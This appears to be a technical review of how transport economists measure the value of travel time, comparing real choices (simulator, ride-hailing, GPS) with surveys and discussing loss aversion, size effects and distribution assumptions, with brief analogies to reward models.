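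Each choice was between a motorway and an urban road. The motorway always took 6 minutes and cost 1, 2 or 3 Australian dollars. The urban road was free, but it had traffic lights and took between 4 and 12 minutes. Participants saw the possible times before they chose. In one choice, the urban road took 8, 10 or 12 minutes, with 10 the most likely, and the motorway toll was A$2. Taking the motorway saved 4 minutes on average, so the boundary value was A$30 an hour for anyone who didn't care about reliability.

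Choices in the survey had no consequences, but in the simulator, which the university had built from real cars, participants had to pay the tolls and spend the travel time that followed from their choices. They started with A$60, which they would take home as a gift card, and a jar of one-dollar coins represented this money. When someone chose the motorway, the researchers took the toll out of the jar, and the participant drove for 6 minutes. Someone who chose the urban road drew one of five face-down cards, each with a travel time on it, and then drove for that long. Red lights and computer-controlled cars prevented them from arriving sooner. Participants could leave when they had finished all five drives, so saving time on a drive let them leave earlier.

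### Fewer people paid, but the value of time was higher

Participants chose the motorway 36% of the time in the survey and 26% of the time in the simulator. People were less willing to pay when the money was real, which looks like the opposite of the Californian result.

The estimated value of time nevertheless went up. It depends on how people weigh each extra minute against each extra dollar, not on a general reluctance to use a toll road. Fayyaz and colleagues fitted a latent class model, which divides people into groups with different preferences, and found two groups of about equal size. One disliked unreliable travel times and, in the simulator, avoided the toll road whatever the toll. The other reacted mainly to the size of the toll.

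In the simulator, each extra dollar of toll affected choices about a third as much as in the survey. Each extra minute affected them about three quarters as much, though this drop was not statistically significant. The value of time is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, so it was higher in the simulator because the cost coefficient shrank more.

| Group | Survey, A$ an hour | Simulator, as published | Simulator, recalculated from the coefficients |
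|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the toll road | 33.63 | 44.88 | about 80 |
| Reacts to the size of the toll | 13.00 | 17.35 | about 31 |

The last two columns ought to match, but they don't. For the group that avoids the toll road, the published coefficients give

(0.926 × 0.757) / (1.652 × 0.317) = A$1.34 a minute, or about A$80 an hour

In both versions, the simulator value is higher than the survey value, as in California, but the size of the difference is unreliable. Fayyaz and colleagues could not rule out that the true values are the same, which they attributed to the small sample.

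The change in how people treated the toll is more informative than the hourly values. For the group that avoids the toll road, the model subtracts 1.65 from the motorway's appeal for each dollar of toll in the survey. In the simulator, it subtracts a fixed 2.53 because the road has a toll, plus 0.52 for each dollar.

| Toll | Subtracted in the survey | Subtracted in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A$1 | 1.65 | 3.05 |
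| A$2 | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| A$3 | 4.96 | 4.10 |

Real money made low tolls deter drivers more and high tolls deter them less, so no single multiplier could convert the survey answers into the simulator choices. The split between the fixed part of this deterrent and the part per dollar is uncertain. The motorway was never free, which makes it hard to separate a dislike of toll roads from a dislike of paying the first dollar. Fayyaz and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a toll of zero.

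Drivers in Los Angeles also responded to something besides the minutes saved, but it led them to pay more, apparently because many were in a hurry. The simulator used real time and money, but participants had no real reason to travel, and Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the consequences of arriving late. Some participants may also have enjoyed the driving, or the gamble of drawing a card.

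The order of the two tasks also affected the results. Among people who took the survey first, the share choosing the motorway fell from 34% in the survey to 22% in the simulator. The difference was smaller among those who drove first, with 33% choosing it in the simulator and 39% in the later survey. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that people may learn what they want by driving and remember it when they fill in the survey. If so, a few drives in a simulator could improve a much longer survey. But the people who drove first also chose more erratically in both tasks, so the explanation is uncertain.

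Fayyaz and colleagues review two other experiments that also found that real consequences change the value of time. In one, Krčál and colleagues got significantly lower values from hypothetical choices, although they made only one of each person's 80 choices real. Both experiments used different people for the real and hypothetical choices, so differences between the samples could explain some of the effect.

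### What passengers pay to wait less

Ride-hailing companies have records of millions of real choices between time and money. Research with these records shows how much people pay for time and how widely the amount varies. It doesn't measure hypothetical bias directly, because nobody surveyed the same passengers about the same choices.

*The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) used two experiments at the ride-hailing company Lyft, covering 13 American cities, 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million sessions in which someone opened the app and saw a price and a waiting time. Lyft normally raises its prices when many people want a ride, which makes it hard to separate the effects of price and demand. In the first experiment, Lyft therefore raised or lowered prices for randomly chosen customers. It also passed over the nearest drivers for some customers,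 which lengthened their waits by an average of 1.6 minutes. The second experiment varied only the waits.

A 1% higher price reduced demand by about 0.59%, and a 1% longer wait reduced it by about 0.043%. The researchers converted these figures into a value of time with

value of time = (0.043 / 0.59) × (average fare / average wait)

The result was $19.38 an hour in 2015 dollars, with a standard error of $1.39. The first ratio is small, but the average wait was only about three minutes, so 1% of it is about two seconds.

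This value is around 75% of the average wage after tax. The US government used at most $14.20 an hour, and Goldszmidt and colleagues conclude that the government therefore undervalues projects that save time. But the government's figure is a rule of thumb, between a third and a half of the wage, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether surveys give values that are too low.

Applying the Lyft figure to roads also assumes that a minute spent waiting for a car is worth the same as a minute spent in one. Goldszmidt and colleagues make this assumption and note that nobody has run the experiment that would test it. They think their figure may be too low for gridlock, since some customers can do other things while they wait. But someone standing on a street corner may mind waiting more than riding.

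Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied Liftago, a Prague taxi app whose choices closely resemble those in a travel survey. When a passenger requests a ride, nearby drivers bid for it, and the passenger sees each driver's price and waiting time. Suppose one taxi costs $11 and arrives in 4 minutes, while another costs $10 and arrives in 9. The faster taxi costs $1 more and saves 5 minutes, so the boundary value is $12 an hour. Between 58% and 70% of the auctions, depending on the time of day, involved this kind of trade-off.

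The data cover 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids. Drivers may bid more when demand is high, so the researchers relied on differences in bids that arise because some drivers habitually bid more than others and passengers get whichever drivers happen to be near. The average value of time was $14.05 an hour. This is well above Prague's average wage of about $9.50, but taxi passengers earn more than most people. In a survey by the app's operator, they reported an average wage of $15.23.

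Many passengers used the app repeatedly, so Buchholz and colleagues could also estimate the value of time for individual passengers. It averaged $22.76 an hour among passengers who were sensitive to waiting but not to price, and $4.91 among those who were sensitive to price but not to waiting. Differences between people accounted for much more of the variation than time of day or location did, so even a perfectly measured value for taxi passengers would be a poor guide to what bus passengers would pay to save time.

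*Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (Kreindler, 2024) reports a field experiment with congestion charges in Bangalore. An early draft, *The Welfare Effect of Road Congestion Pricing* (2018), describes how a smartphone app recorded the precise routes of more than 100,000 commuter trips. The commuters' responses to the charges implied a high value of time and only moderate flexibility about when to travel. Even so, Kreindler's simulations suggest that the best possible charges would benefit commuters little, because taking some cars off Bangalore's roads at peak times would not speed up the rest very much.

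### Tracked trips that agree with surveys

In Yorkshire, real choices gave much the same values of travel time as surveys. Tsoleridis and colleagues used two weeks of GPS data from the phones of 540 people, covering 12,524 trips. A household questionnaire provided some information about the participants' circumstances. The researchers fitted a mixed logit to choices between modes of transport, such as car and bus. They then applied the model to trips from the National Travel Survey to make the results represent the whole country, and adjusted for distance.

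The resulting values were similar to the official British ones. On this evidence, the official commuting value is about right, and multiplying it by 1.8 would make it far too high.

The agreement is not a clean test of hypothetical bias, though. The official survey used different people and asked them to choose between two versions of a trip by the same mode, while the tracked travellers chose between modes. Both sets of results also went through several adjustments before the comparison, so errors could have cancelled out.

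Tabasi and colleagues collected both tracked trips and survey answers in a single study in Sydney, where the simulator experiment also took place. Dekker and colleagues report that the value of time in a car was somewhat higher from the tracked trips than from the survey answers. The difference is in the same direction as in California, but the confidence intervals largely overlapped, so it can't be distinguished from chance.

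Survey design may partly explain why these gaps differ so much. Li, Hensher and Ho (2020), in *An empirical investigation of values of travel time savings*, compared their own results with those of earlier studies and found that survey design significantly affects the ratio between the two values. The gap was much smaller when the survey both showed the full range of times a trip might take and built the options around a real alternative that the traveller knew.

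The SR91 survey did neither of these fully. Its scenarios stated how often long delays occurred, but not the full range of travel times. Fayyaz and colleagues also point out that the researchers did not build the questions around each driver's own trip, although they sorted drivers into nine bands by travel time. A better questionnaire might have narrowed the Californian gap with the same drivers. Planners therefore have no good reason to apply the ratio of 1.8, which comes from one survey about one road, to another survey.

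### What real choices leave out

If no fixed correction exists, the obvious alternative to surveys is to use real choices, though records of these usually leave out what else the person could have done. Lyft knows who closed the app without ordering a ride, but not whether they took a bus, walked or stayed at home. Developers who learn from how people use a chatbot have a similar problem when a user leaves halfway through an answer.

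Analysts can fill in the missing options, for example by looking up the train time for the same trip on an online map, but they may include options that the traveller never had. Suppose a commuter drives because the only bus leaves before her children's school opens. If analysts assume she could have taken the bus, they will treat the cost of driving as money she paid to save time. Tsoleridis and colleagues mention this kind of error as a possible reason why real choices tend to give higher values than surveys. Some apparent hypothetical bias may therefore come from mistakes in analysing the real data.

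Even the option the traveller chose is only partly recorded. A GPS track shows where and when someone travelled, but not why or what they paid. Researchers can ask travellers for these details, but not everyone answers. Mabit, Pilegaard and colleagues (2025), in *A prestudy on the value of travel time*, add that analysts rarely know which costs people have in mind. For example, one driver may think only of parking, while another also counts fuel.

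There are also few places where people can buy time directly. Dekker and colleagues note that most British drivers can do so only on a handful of toll roads, bridges and tunnels, though a minority can also choose between slow and fast charging for an electric car. They think analysts could address this by studying choices between modes of transport, as in Yorkshire. Dekker and colleagues believe it is feasible to separate the value of time from a preference for trains or cars, which the model would need to do.

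More data doesn't make up for missing information. Dekker and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which Andersson tried to estimate values of travel time for long-distance trips from mobile-phone records. The values had wide confidence intervals, changed a lot between versions of the model, and mostly disagreed with earlier Swedish evidence.

### What British and Danish researchers now recommend

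Dekker and colleagues wrote their 2025 report to advise the Department for Transport on its next national study. They call combining data from real choices and surveys "a promising avenue". Real choices would set the overall level of the value of time, and surveys would measure what can't easily be learned from those choices, such as how much worse a minute is in heavy traffic. For example, if tracked trips gave £10 an hour for ordinary driving, and survey respondents treated a minute in heavy traffic as 1.5 times as bad, the value for heavy traffic would be £15 an hour.

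This only works if surveys get such comparisons right even when they get the overall level wrong. The simulator experiment offers some support. Fayyaz and colleagues found that participants' sensitivity to tolls changed significantly when the money became real, but found no significant change in their sensitivity to travel time or unreliability. They suggest that a survey may be enough for studies that involve only time and reliability. But with 72 people in the model, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

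For the next British study, Dekker and colleagues more cautiously recommend using real choices mainly to check the survey values, with a trip-tracking app that includes questions about each trip. If the check works, they see a case for giving real choices priority later. They worry that switching to a different kind of data would break continuity, because nobody could tell whether a change in the results came from travellers' values or from the new method. If the Department does switch, they advise repeating the old survey on a small scale to separate the two effects.

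Denmark's official values of travel time are based on a 2004 survey. Mabit and colleagues recommend that a new study use both kinds of data for cars and public transport, and only surveys for walking and cycling. They don't say which kind of data should set the overall level of the values when the two disagree.

They also describe a new source of real choices, a Danish experiment with road charges that ran from 2023 to 2025. They expected it to yield data on about 800,000 car trips by some 2,000 families, each recording its driving for a year. The charges depended on where and when people drove, changed over time for each family, and differed at random between families. Two families could therefore face different prices for the same trip in the same traffic, which almost never happens on ordinary roads.

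## British surveys in which the question changed the value of time

British researchers have measured how much the type of question affects the value of time by asking the same travellers several kinds of question about time and money. The resulting values disagree. All the choices were hypothetical, so the difference between real and hypothetical choices can't explain the disagreement.

### Three games about the same trip

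The national survey behind the Department for Transport's current values took place in 2014 and 2015. Interviewers approached people during their journeys, or telephoned them, and asked about a recent trip (Hess, Daly and colleagues, 2017, *A framework for capturing heterogeneity, heteroscedasticity, non-linearity, reference dependence and design artefacts*). The researchers analysed answers from 7,692 people, who each played three "games" of five choices. Nearly every choice was between two versions of the recent trip.

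In the first game, the two versions differed only in travel time and cost. The second game added reliability by showing five travel times for each version, to represent how long the same trip might take on different days. The third game added travel conditions. Car drivers saw how many minutes they would spend in free-flowing traffic, light congestion and heavy congestion, while many public transport passengers saw how crowded the vehicle would be.

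In the third game, car commuters were willing to pay about 2.7 times as much to avoid a minute in heavy congestion as to avoid a minute in free-flowing traffic. The questions in the first game didn't describe traffic conditions, so its value of time should fall between those two. For changes of around ten minutes, it usually did. But for a one-minute change it was about as low as the value for free-flowing traffic, and for large enough changes it was higher than the value for heavy congestion. The second game gave different values again.

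Respondents probably didn't imagine an open road whenever the change was small and a jam whenever it was large. Hess and colleagues therefore find it very hard to say what kind of travel time the first game measures. They kept it mainly to allow comparison with earlier British studies. *A critical appraisal of the use of simple time-money trade-offs* (Hess, Daly and Börjesson, 2020) raises the same problem about recent European studies. Values differ between formats, and it isn't clear how respondents interpret "travel time" in a question that offers only a time and a price.

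### Four kinds of question

Even within the simplest game, questions differ in how the options compare with the trip the person already makes. Suppose someone's current trip takes 30 minutes and costs £5. A researcher can ask about ten minutes and £2 in four ways.

| Kind of question | Slower, cheaper option | Faster, more expensive option |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to save time | 30 minutes, £5 (current trip) | 20 minutes, £7 |
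| Be paid to lose time | 40 minutes, £3 | 30 minutes, £5 (current trip) |
| Choose between two gains | 30 minutes, £3 | 20 minutes, £5 |
| Choose between two losses | 40 minutes, £5 | 30 minutes, £7 |

In every row, the faster option saves ten minutes and costs £2 more, so the boundary value is £12 an hour. Because the simple logit formula uses only the differences between the two options, it predicts that the same share of people will choose the faster option in all four rows.

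Two large surveys asked all four kinds of question and found nothing like this. De Borger and Fosgerau (2008), in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time*, analysed 16,559 answers from 2,131 Danish car drivers. Ojeda-Cabral, Hess and Batley (2016), in *Understanding valuation of travel time changes*, analysed the answers of about 1,800 car travellers in the previous British national survey, from 1994. The table gives the median values of time.

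| Kind of question | Denmark, kroner an hour | Britain in 1994, £ an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to save time | 8.7 | 0.76 |
| Choose between two gains | 14.6 | 2.20 |
| Choose between two losses | 24.9 | 1.24 |
| Be paid to lose time | 38.4 | 5.98 |

Danish drivers wanted more than four times as much money to accept a longer trip as they would pay for a shorter one. In Britain the ratio was nearly eight. Standard economic theory allows for a small gap, because paying makes people slightly poorer and being paid makes them slightly richer. But most of the sums were the price of a coffee or less, far too little to change what anyone can afford.

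### Recovering a value that doesn't depend on the starting point

De Borger and Fosgerau explain the gap by reference dependence: drivers judge each option as a gain or loss relative to their current trip. In their model, each driver has an underlying value of time, w, which doesn't depend on that reference point. The researcher must recover w from answers distorted by loss aversion, the extra weight drivers give to losses.

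In the simplest version of the model, a loss counts for k times its underlying worth and a gain counts for 1/k, where k is greater than one. Time and money each have their own k. Someone who pays to save time loses money, which counts for too much, and gains time, which counts for too little. Both distortions reduce what the person will pay, so the survey finds

pay to save time: w / (k_time × k_money)

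Someone who accepts money for a longer trip loses time and gains money, so both distortions now push the value up:

be paid to lose time: w × k_time × k_money

In the other two kinds of question, the distortions partly cancel:

two gains: w × k_money / k_time

two losses: w × k_time / k_money

Multiplying the first two values together removes both ks and leaves w², so w is the square root of their product. This is the geometric mean. If people will pay £6 an hour to gain time and want £24 an hour to lose it, the underlying value is

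√(6 × 24) = £12 an hour

The ordinary average of £6 and £24, which is £15, is too high because loss aversion divides the true value by a factor in one case and multiplies it by the same factor in the other. Here the true value is £12 and the factor is 2.

The values from the two gains and the two losses also multiply to w², so the model predicts that both pairs of questions will give the same geometric mean. In Denmark they nearly do, at 18.3 and 19.1 kroner an hour. The British figures fit less well, with geometric means of £2.13 and £1.65. A model with only w and the two ks fits the Danish answers almost as well as one with a separate value for each kind of question. In that model, a lost minute counts about 2.7 times as much as a gained minute, and a lost krone about 1.6 times as much as a gained one.

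The method also assumes that people underweight gains by the same factor as they overweight losses, which De Borger and Fosgerau say they can't verify. If people instead judge gains correctly and only overweight losses, the choice between two gains is undistorted and the true Danish value is 14.6 kroner. If they judge losses correctly and underweight gains, the true value is 24.9 kroner. The geometric mean is a reasonable compromise, but we can't tell from the choices whether it is the right one.

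Hess and colleagues nevertheless used this method for the 2014–15 survey. They saw little alternative to averaging gains and losses in some way, partly because they didn't know whether people are as loss averse in real life as they are in surveys.

### Why officials had to choose ten minutes

The value of a minute also depends on how many minutes are at stake, and averaging gains and losses doesn't solve this problem. In the first British game, car commuters valued a ten-minute change at £11.70 an hour. The published coefficients imply that this hourly value is proportional to the number of minutes raised to the power of 0.4, which gives the other rows of the table.

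| Change in travel time | Value, £ an hour | Value of the whole change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.66 | 8p |
| 5 minutes | 8.86 | 74p |
| 10 minutes | 11.70 | £1.95 |
| 20 minutes | 15.43 | £5.14 |

De Borger and Fosgerau found a similar pattern in Denmark and offered an explanation. People may care less about each extra pound or minute than about the one before. If this effect is stronger for money than for time, people will pay more per minute for a larger saving. For example, a driver who will pay £1 to save five minutes might pay £2.50 to save ten, because the second pound matters less to them than the first.

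With the Danish questions, researchers could only compare the two effects. The newer British questions varied more, so Hess and colleagues could estimate each effect separately. Their results for car commuters don't fit the explanation well. Each extra minute mattered more to these commuters than the last, whereas the theory predicts diminishing sensitivity, and their sensitivity to money didn't fall as the amounts grew. Car drivers on other trips outside work did show diminishing sensitivity to money, but they also became more sensitive to time.

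Whatever the cause, size effects make it difficult to value a road. Suppose a new road saves each commuter ten minutes. If the government builds it in one go, the saving is worth £1.95 per trip, according to the table. If the government builds it in two stages that each save five minutes, each stage is worth 74p per trip and the total is £1.48, about a quarter less for the same road.

Most governments avoid this by using a single hourly value for savings of every size, but they still have to decide which size of change to take that value from. The British researchers and the Department settled on ten minutes, partly because the survey included enough changes around that size. If they had chosen twenty, the value for car commuters would have been about a third higher. Hess and colleagues report that Denmark also chose ten minutes, while Norway used ten for short trips and fifteen for long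 ones. They describe Sweden's choice of fifteen and twenty as essentially arbitrary.

### Are small savings worth less?

Many transport projects save a lot of people a few minutes each, so a lower value for small savings would make some of these projects look much worse. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues trace one side of the dispute to Welch and Williams, who argued in 1997 that appraisals should value small changes, typically those under ten minutes, at a lower rate. Surveys support their view, and some respondents seem to ignore small changes altogether, perhaps because two minutes is too short to do anything useful with.

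The main argument for valuing small time savings at the full rate is that the values of a project's stages have to add up to the value of the whole project. Otherwise, the case for a road would depend on how many stages it was divided into. This is a strong reason for governments to use a single rate in their accounts, but it isn't evidence that people value small savings at that rate.

Opponents also doubt the survey evidence. *Sign-dependent Value of Time in Stated Preference* (Van de Kaa, 2010) reports that Mackie and colleagues found low values for small changes in the 1994 data but suspected that the artificial questions were responsible. A survey asks people to imagine a single trip that is two minutes shorter, and most can't rearrange their day around that. A road stays open for decades, and in that time people can change when they leave home or where they work. So a low value for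 two minutes in a survey could be an honest answer to the question but a poor guide to the long-run benefit.

Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues quote a description of size effects as "perhaps the outstanding unresolved issue" in this kind of valuation. They tried to estimate the effect of the number of minutes separately from that of the boundary value, but often couldn't when they looked at a narrow range of boundary values. The evidence for size effects therefore depends partly on which questions a survey includes.

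### Time, money and safety don't agree

The questions so far all compared time with money. Hess, Orr and Sheldon (2012), in *Consistency and fungibility of monetary valuations in transport*, added safety and tested whether people trade the three at consistent rates. They surveyed 397 people who had recently taken a train journey of about an hour to or from London. Each person made five choices between time and money, five between safety and money, and five between safety and time, in random order.

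The measure of safety was the number of minor injuries a year on trains to and from London. The current figure was about 4,000, and the options ranged from 3,200 to 4,800. In one choice, for example, a passenger might decide whether a slower train was worth taking if it meant fewer injuries. At the average fare of £15, the answers gave three rates of exchange:

1 minute = 11.07p

1,000 fewer injuries = £3.34

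1,000 fewer injuries = 42.75 minutes

If people judge everything on a single scale of utility, any two of these rates determine the third. A thousand fewer injuries are worth 42.75 minutes, and each minute is worth 11.07p, so that reduction should be worth £4.73. But when people compared safety with money directly, the value was £3.34. Dividing £3.34 by 42.75 minutes gives 7.81p a minute, which is 29% less than the direct value of 11.07p.

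Someone who followed all three rates would refuse to pay £2 for 500 fewer injuries, because the direct value is only £1.67. But they would accept a journey 20 minutes longer for the same reduction in injuries, which is worth about 21 minutes to them, and then pay £2.21 to get the 20 minutes back. They would end up with the original travel time and 500 fewer injuries, having paid more than the £2 they refused.

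People answered the safety questions more erratically, but as on SR91, a difference in scale can't explain the disagreement. Chance is harder to rule out. Three separate models fit the answers significantly better than a single model that forces the rates to agree, but this comparison treats a person's repeated answers as independent. Using the published standard errors, which allow for repeated answers, and assuming the errors in the three rates are independent, the disagreement is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

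Hess, Orr and Sheldon suggest that people think about the three trade-offs differently. Passengers often pay to save time, and they pay for safety when they buy insurance or cycle helmets. They rarely exchange safety for time, and when a question asks them to, they may feel that safety ought to come first. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The result matters because analysts often combine rates from different questions. A study might measure how many minutes people would give up for a more reliable train, then convert those minutes into pounds using an existing value of time. The proposal to take the overall value of time from real choices and the extra cost of congestion from surveys also combines two sources, although both rates concern time. Reward models also rely on consistency across questions, because they give each response a single score. If annotators prefer A to B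 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1. The gap between A and C must then be about 2, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A to C 88% of the time, whether or not they do.

### Survey artefact or real preference?

Travellers may really mind losing ten minutes much more than they enjoy gaining ten, or the survey may create that impression. Van de Kaa traces this dispute to the 1994 British data. Bates, and later Mackie and colleagues, added a bonus to their models for any option that was the respondent's current trip. With this bonus, the gap disappeared between what people would pay to save time and what they would accept to lose it. They concluded that people had picked the familiar trip to make the survey easier, and that there was no reason to value lost and saved time differently.

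But loss-averse people also tend to keep their current trip, so the bonus fits both explanations. Van de Kaa used Dutch surveys from 1988 and 1997 to try to tell the two explanations apart. The surveys had twelve questions, four of which offered the current trip as an option. Of the 4,035 car drivers who answered all four, 1,247 chose the current trip every time. If these drivers were avoiding effort, they should also have answered carelessly on the other eight questions, which didn't offer the current trip.

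Van de Kaa found little sign that drivers answered carelessly. Only 30 skipped four or more of the eight questions, and none followed a fixed pattern, such as alternating between the first and second option. Eight answers can form 256 different sequences, so people who answer at random should rarely produce the same one. On this basis, he estimates that at most about 70 drivers answered randomly. He concludes that loss aversion is real. His test makes general carelessness unlikely, but drivers could still have taken the easy answer when there was one and thought properly about the rest.

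The Danish survey provides better evidence on this point. When drivers chose between two gains or two losses, the current trip wasn't an option, so a habit of choosing it can't explain why the losses gave a much higher value of time. Loss aversion can explain it, if people mind losing time more than losing money. In reanalyses of the 1994 British data, however, Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues found a higher value for the gains, while the models of Mackie and colleagues gave a higher value for the losses, for both commuting and other non-work trips.

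De Borger and Fosgerau also studied mistakes. Each driver saw one question in which one option was both faster and cheaper than the other, and 11.5% chose the worse option. The share was 17.0% when the current trip was the worse option and 4.3% when it was the better one. A habit of choosing the current trip would produce this difference too. But in questions where neither option was the current trip, drivers also made fewer mistakes when the worse option was slower than their current trip (8.5%) than when it was more expensive (16.3%). This again suggests they were especially keen to avoid losing time.

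Other results show that the survey itself can change the estimated value of time. In the first British game, the estimate for car commuters was about a fifth lower when the cheaper option appeared on the left of the screen, although an option's position doesn't affect how much anyone values their time.

The prices in the questions matter too. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues divided the 1994 answers into four groups by boundary value and fitted the same model to each. The estimated value of time rose with the prices in the questions, even though most drivers had answers in all four groups.

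| Boundary values in the questions, £ an hour | Estimated mean value of time, £ an hour |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 1.20 | 1.73 |
| 2.10 to 3.00 | 2.77 |
| 4.20 to 6.00 | 5.17 |
| 9.00 to 15.00 | 6.53 |

This doesn't prove that higher prices made drivers value their time more. Answers to questions at around £1 an hour give little information about people whose value is £10, so the estimate depends on the model's assumption about how many such people there are. But an analyst who asked only about high prices would report a value nearly four times as high as one who asked only about low prices. The 2014–15 survey reduced this risk by using a much wider range of boundary values.

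Hess and colleagues also suspect that simple questions encourage people to think in terms of gains and losses, because people who see only a time and a price can easily compare each option with their own trip. In their final models for car drivers, 11 coefficients capture effects of gains, losses or the size of a change in the first game, compared with 8 in the second and 2 in the third. The pattern is weaker for rail passengers, with 8, 9 and 6. Everyone also started with the first game, when their own trip was probably freshest in their minds, so the order of the games could explain some of the difference. A later Dutch national study found no such effect on the value of time, which suggests that loss aversion is not equally strong in every survey.

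The most plausible reading is that people do judge options against their current trip, and that simple questions make them do so more than they otherwise would. Whether people's own tendency or the simple questions contribute more may not matter much for valuing a new road. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues point out that loss aversion is a short-term reaction, while governments appraise projects over decades. Ten years after a road opens, few drivers will still compare their journey with the one they used to make.

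Officials therefore have good reason to remove the effect of the starting point from their values even if loss aversion is real. Asking questions that are less sensitive to the starting point would be even better. Hess and colleagues favour more detailed questions, like those in the third game. For car drivers, that game gave values that didn't depend on the size of the change, so nobody had to pick a particular size, such as ten minutes, to calculate them.

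## Dutch and Scandinavian studies of who answers and how much people differ

The average value of time depends on how much travellers differ from each other and on who agrees to answer, as well as on the wording of the questions. Dutch and Scandinavian researchers have studied the first two closely, partly because these problems arose in their own work. In 2009, a Dutch national survey gave such low values that the researchers recruited new respondents.

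### Why the average depends on a few people

In a mixed logit, the kind of model used to measure how much drivers on SR91 differ, the analyst chooses a shape for the distribution of values and estimates its centre and spread from people's answers.

The usual choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Nobody then has a negative value of time, and a few people have very high ones. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm,

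mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

Suppose the median is £8 an hour. The mean is about £13 if σ is 1 and about £21 if σ is 1.4. Half of all travellers value their time at less than £8 in both cases, but a road that saves a given number of hours is worth about 60% more when σ is 1.4.

A small group of travellers produces most of this difference. When σ is 1.4, about 10% of travellers value their time at more than £50 an hour, and they account for over half of the mean. When σ is 1, about 3% do, and they account for a fifth of the mean.

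Surveys reveal little about people who value their time above the highest boundary value. Suppose that boundary is £25 an hour and a fifth of respondents still pay. Their answers show only that they value their time at more than £25. If their average is £30, they add £6 to the overall mean, but if it is £100, they add £20. Their answers would be the same in both cases, so the estimated mean depends on the shape of the distribution the analyst chose.

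This happens with real data too. Ojeda-Cabral, Batley and Hess (2016), in *The value of travel time*, fitted the same models to the answers of car drivers in the 1994 British survey and the 2004 Danish one. When they allowed for unexplained differences between people, the mean value of time rose from £2.20 to £4.03 an hour in Britain and from 29 to 86 kroner an hour in Denmark, while the medians hardly changed. The estimates of σ were 1.11 for Britain and 1.47 for Denmark, so the lognormal formula alone makes the Danish mean almost three times the median.

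The highest boundary value in the Danish questions was 200 kroner an hour, so the questions didn't cover values above that. According to the fitted distribution, about 10% of drivers with average incomes and trips had higher values, and these drivers account for more than half of the mean.

Analysts can limit the problem by choosing a distribution with a shorter tail. The British study of 2014–15 used a log-uniform distribution, which spreads the logarithm of the values evenly between two limits. With a median of £8 and a σ of 1.4, its mean is about £18.50, compared with £21 for the lognormal, and its maximum is about £90. Norway and the Netherlands used the lognormal. The Dutch researchers first examined the answers without assuming a distribution, and Dekker and colleagues report that the best candidate distributions differed little.

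### Asking about higher prices

A better solution is to ask more people about very high prices. *Can repeated surveys reveal the variation of the value of travel time* (Börjesson, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2022) describes how Swedish researchers widened the range of prices for this reason. On long-distance trains and buses, the average difference in cost between the two options rose from about €3 in the 1994 survey to about €10 in the 2008 survey, after adjusting for inflation. The differences in time changed much less.

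The prices also have to vary widely for each person. The British survey of 2014–15 covered a very wide range of boundary values across all respondents, but each person answered only five questions about time and cost alone, and nothing guaranteed that those five covered a wide range. The Dutch survey of 2022 asked each person eight such questions. Some used prices drawn at random from set bands, so that everyone saw both low and high prices. Others used prices near the values that the researchers expected, where answers are most informative about a typical traveller.

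Researchers can check whether the range of prices was wide enough by counting the people who never trade, meaning those who always take the cheaper option or always take the faster one. Someone who always pays may value the time saved above every price in the survey, while someone who never pays may value it below every price or object to paying at all. Either way, the survey gives only a lower or an upper limit on that person's value.

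Dekker and colleagues put the share of people who never traded in the simplest game at 26% in the British survey, where that game had five questions, and 7% in the Dutch one, where it had eight. Hess and colleagues report much lower figures for the British data. In most groups of travellers, only 1–2% always chose the fastest option and 5% always chose the cheapest. But Hess and colleagues counted people who did this across all three games, which had fifteen questions in total.

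The number of questions strongly affects how many people always take the cheaper option. Someone who takes it 80% of the time, with each answer independent of the others, has a 33% chance of doing so in all of five questions, 17% in all of eight, and under 4% in all of fifteen. So the Dutch figure would probably have been lower than the British one even if the prices had been the same. The British figure of 26% is more relevant for official values, since the government took those values from the simplest game.

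Dekker and colleagues contrast the realistic choices in the British survey with those in the Dutch one, which included some extreme trade-offs to stop people from always choosing the same kind of trip. But people may not take an absurdly expensive trip seriously, and the reanalysis of the 1994 British survey found that questions with higher prices gave higher values of time. A wider range of prices could therefore reveal the highest values, create some of them, or both.

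### Noise that looks like differences between people

Suppose 40% of respondents pay when the boundary value is £12 an hour. This could be because 40% of people value their time at more than £12 and the rest at less, or because everyone has the same value, slightly below £12, and answers erratically. With only one answer from each person, we can't tell which.

Asking everyone the same question twice would help show whether people differ or answer at random. If people differ and answer consistently, 40% will pay both times and 60% will refuse both times. If everyone is the same and answers at random, with a 40% chance of paying each time, only 16% will pay both times, and 48% will pay once and refuse once. Surveys rarely repeat a question exactly, but several answers from each person at different prices give similar information. This is another reason to ask each person eight questions rather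 than five, and having several answers from each annotator matters just as much for a reward model that pools many annotators' judgements.

The model estimates published by Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues imply that the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of about 1.7 on the logarithmic scale in both Britain and Denmark. The standard deviation between people is smaller, at 1.1 in Britain and 1.5 in Denmark. Even with repeated answers, some of what the models treat as noise may be real variation in how a person values time. The same person may value time more when imagining a trip to the airport than a trip to the shops, or may respond differently to large and small savings.

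The average value of time depends on how analysts interpret the noise. In a British model without unexplained differences between people, Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues got an average of £2.20 an hour when they treated the noise as error. When they treated it as real variation in the value of time, the average was £2.91 with values capped at £15 an hour and £3.48 with a cap of £21. They needed a cap because, with that much noise, the average would otherwise be infinite, but the data don't determine where the cap should be.

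### Four ways to model the noise

Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues also compared random utility with its rival, random valuation, in which the traveller pays for the faster route when

value of time − boundary value + noise > 0

Multiplying everything by the cost coefficient b and by the number of minutes saved doesn't change who pays. With a as the time coefficient, it gives

(a × minutes saved) − (b × extra cost) + (b × minutes saved × noise) > 0

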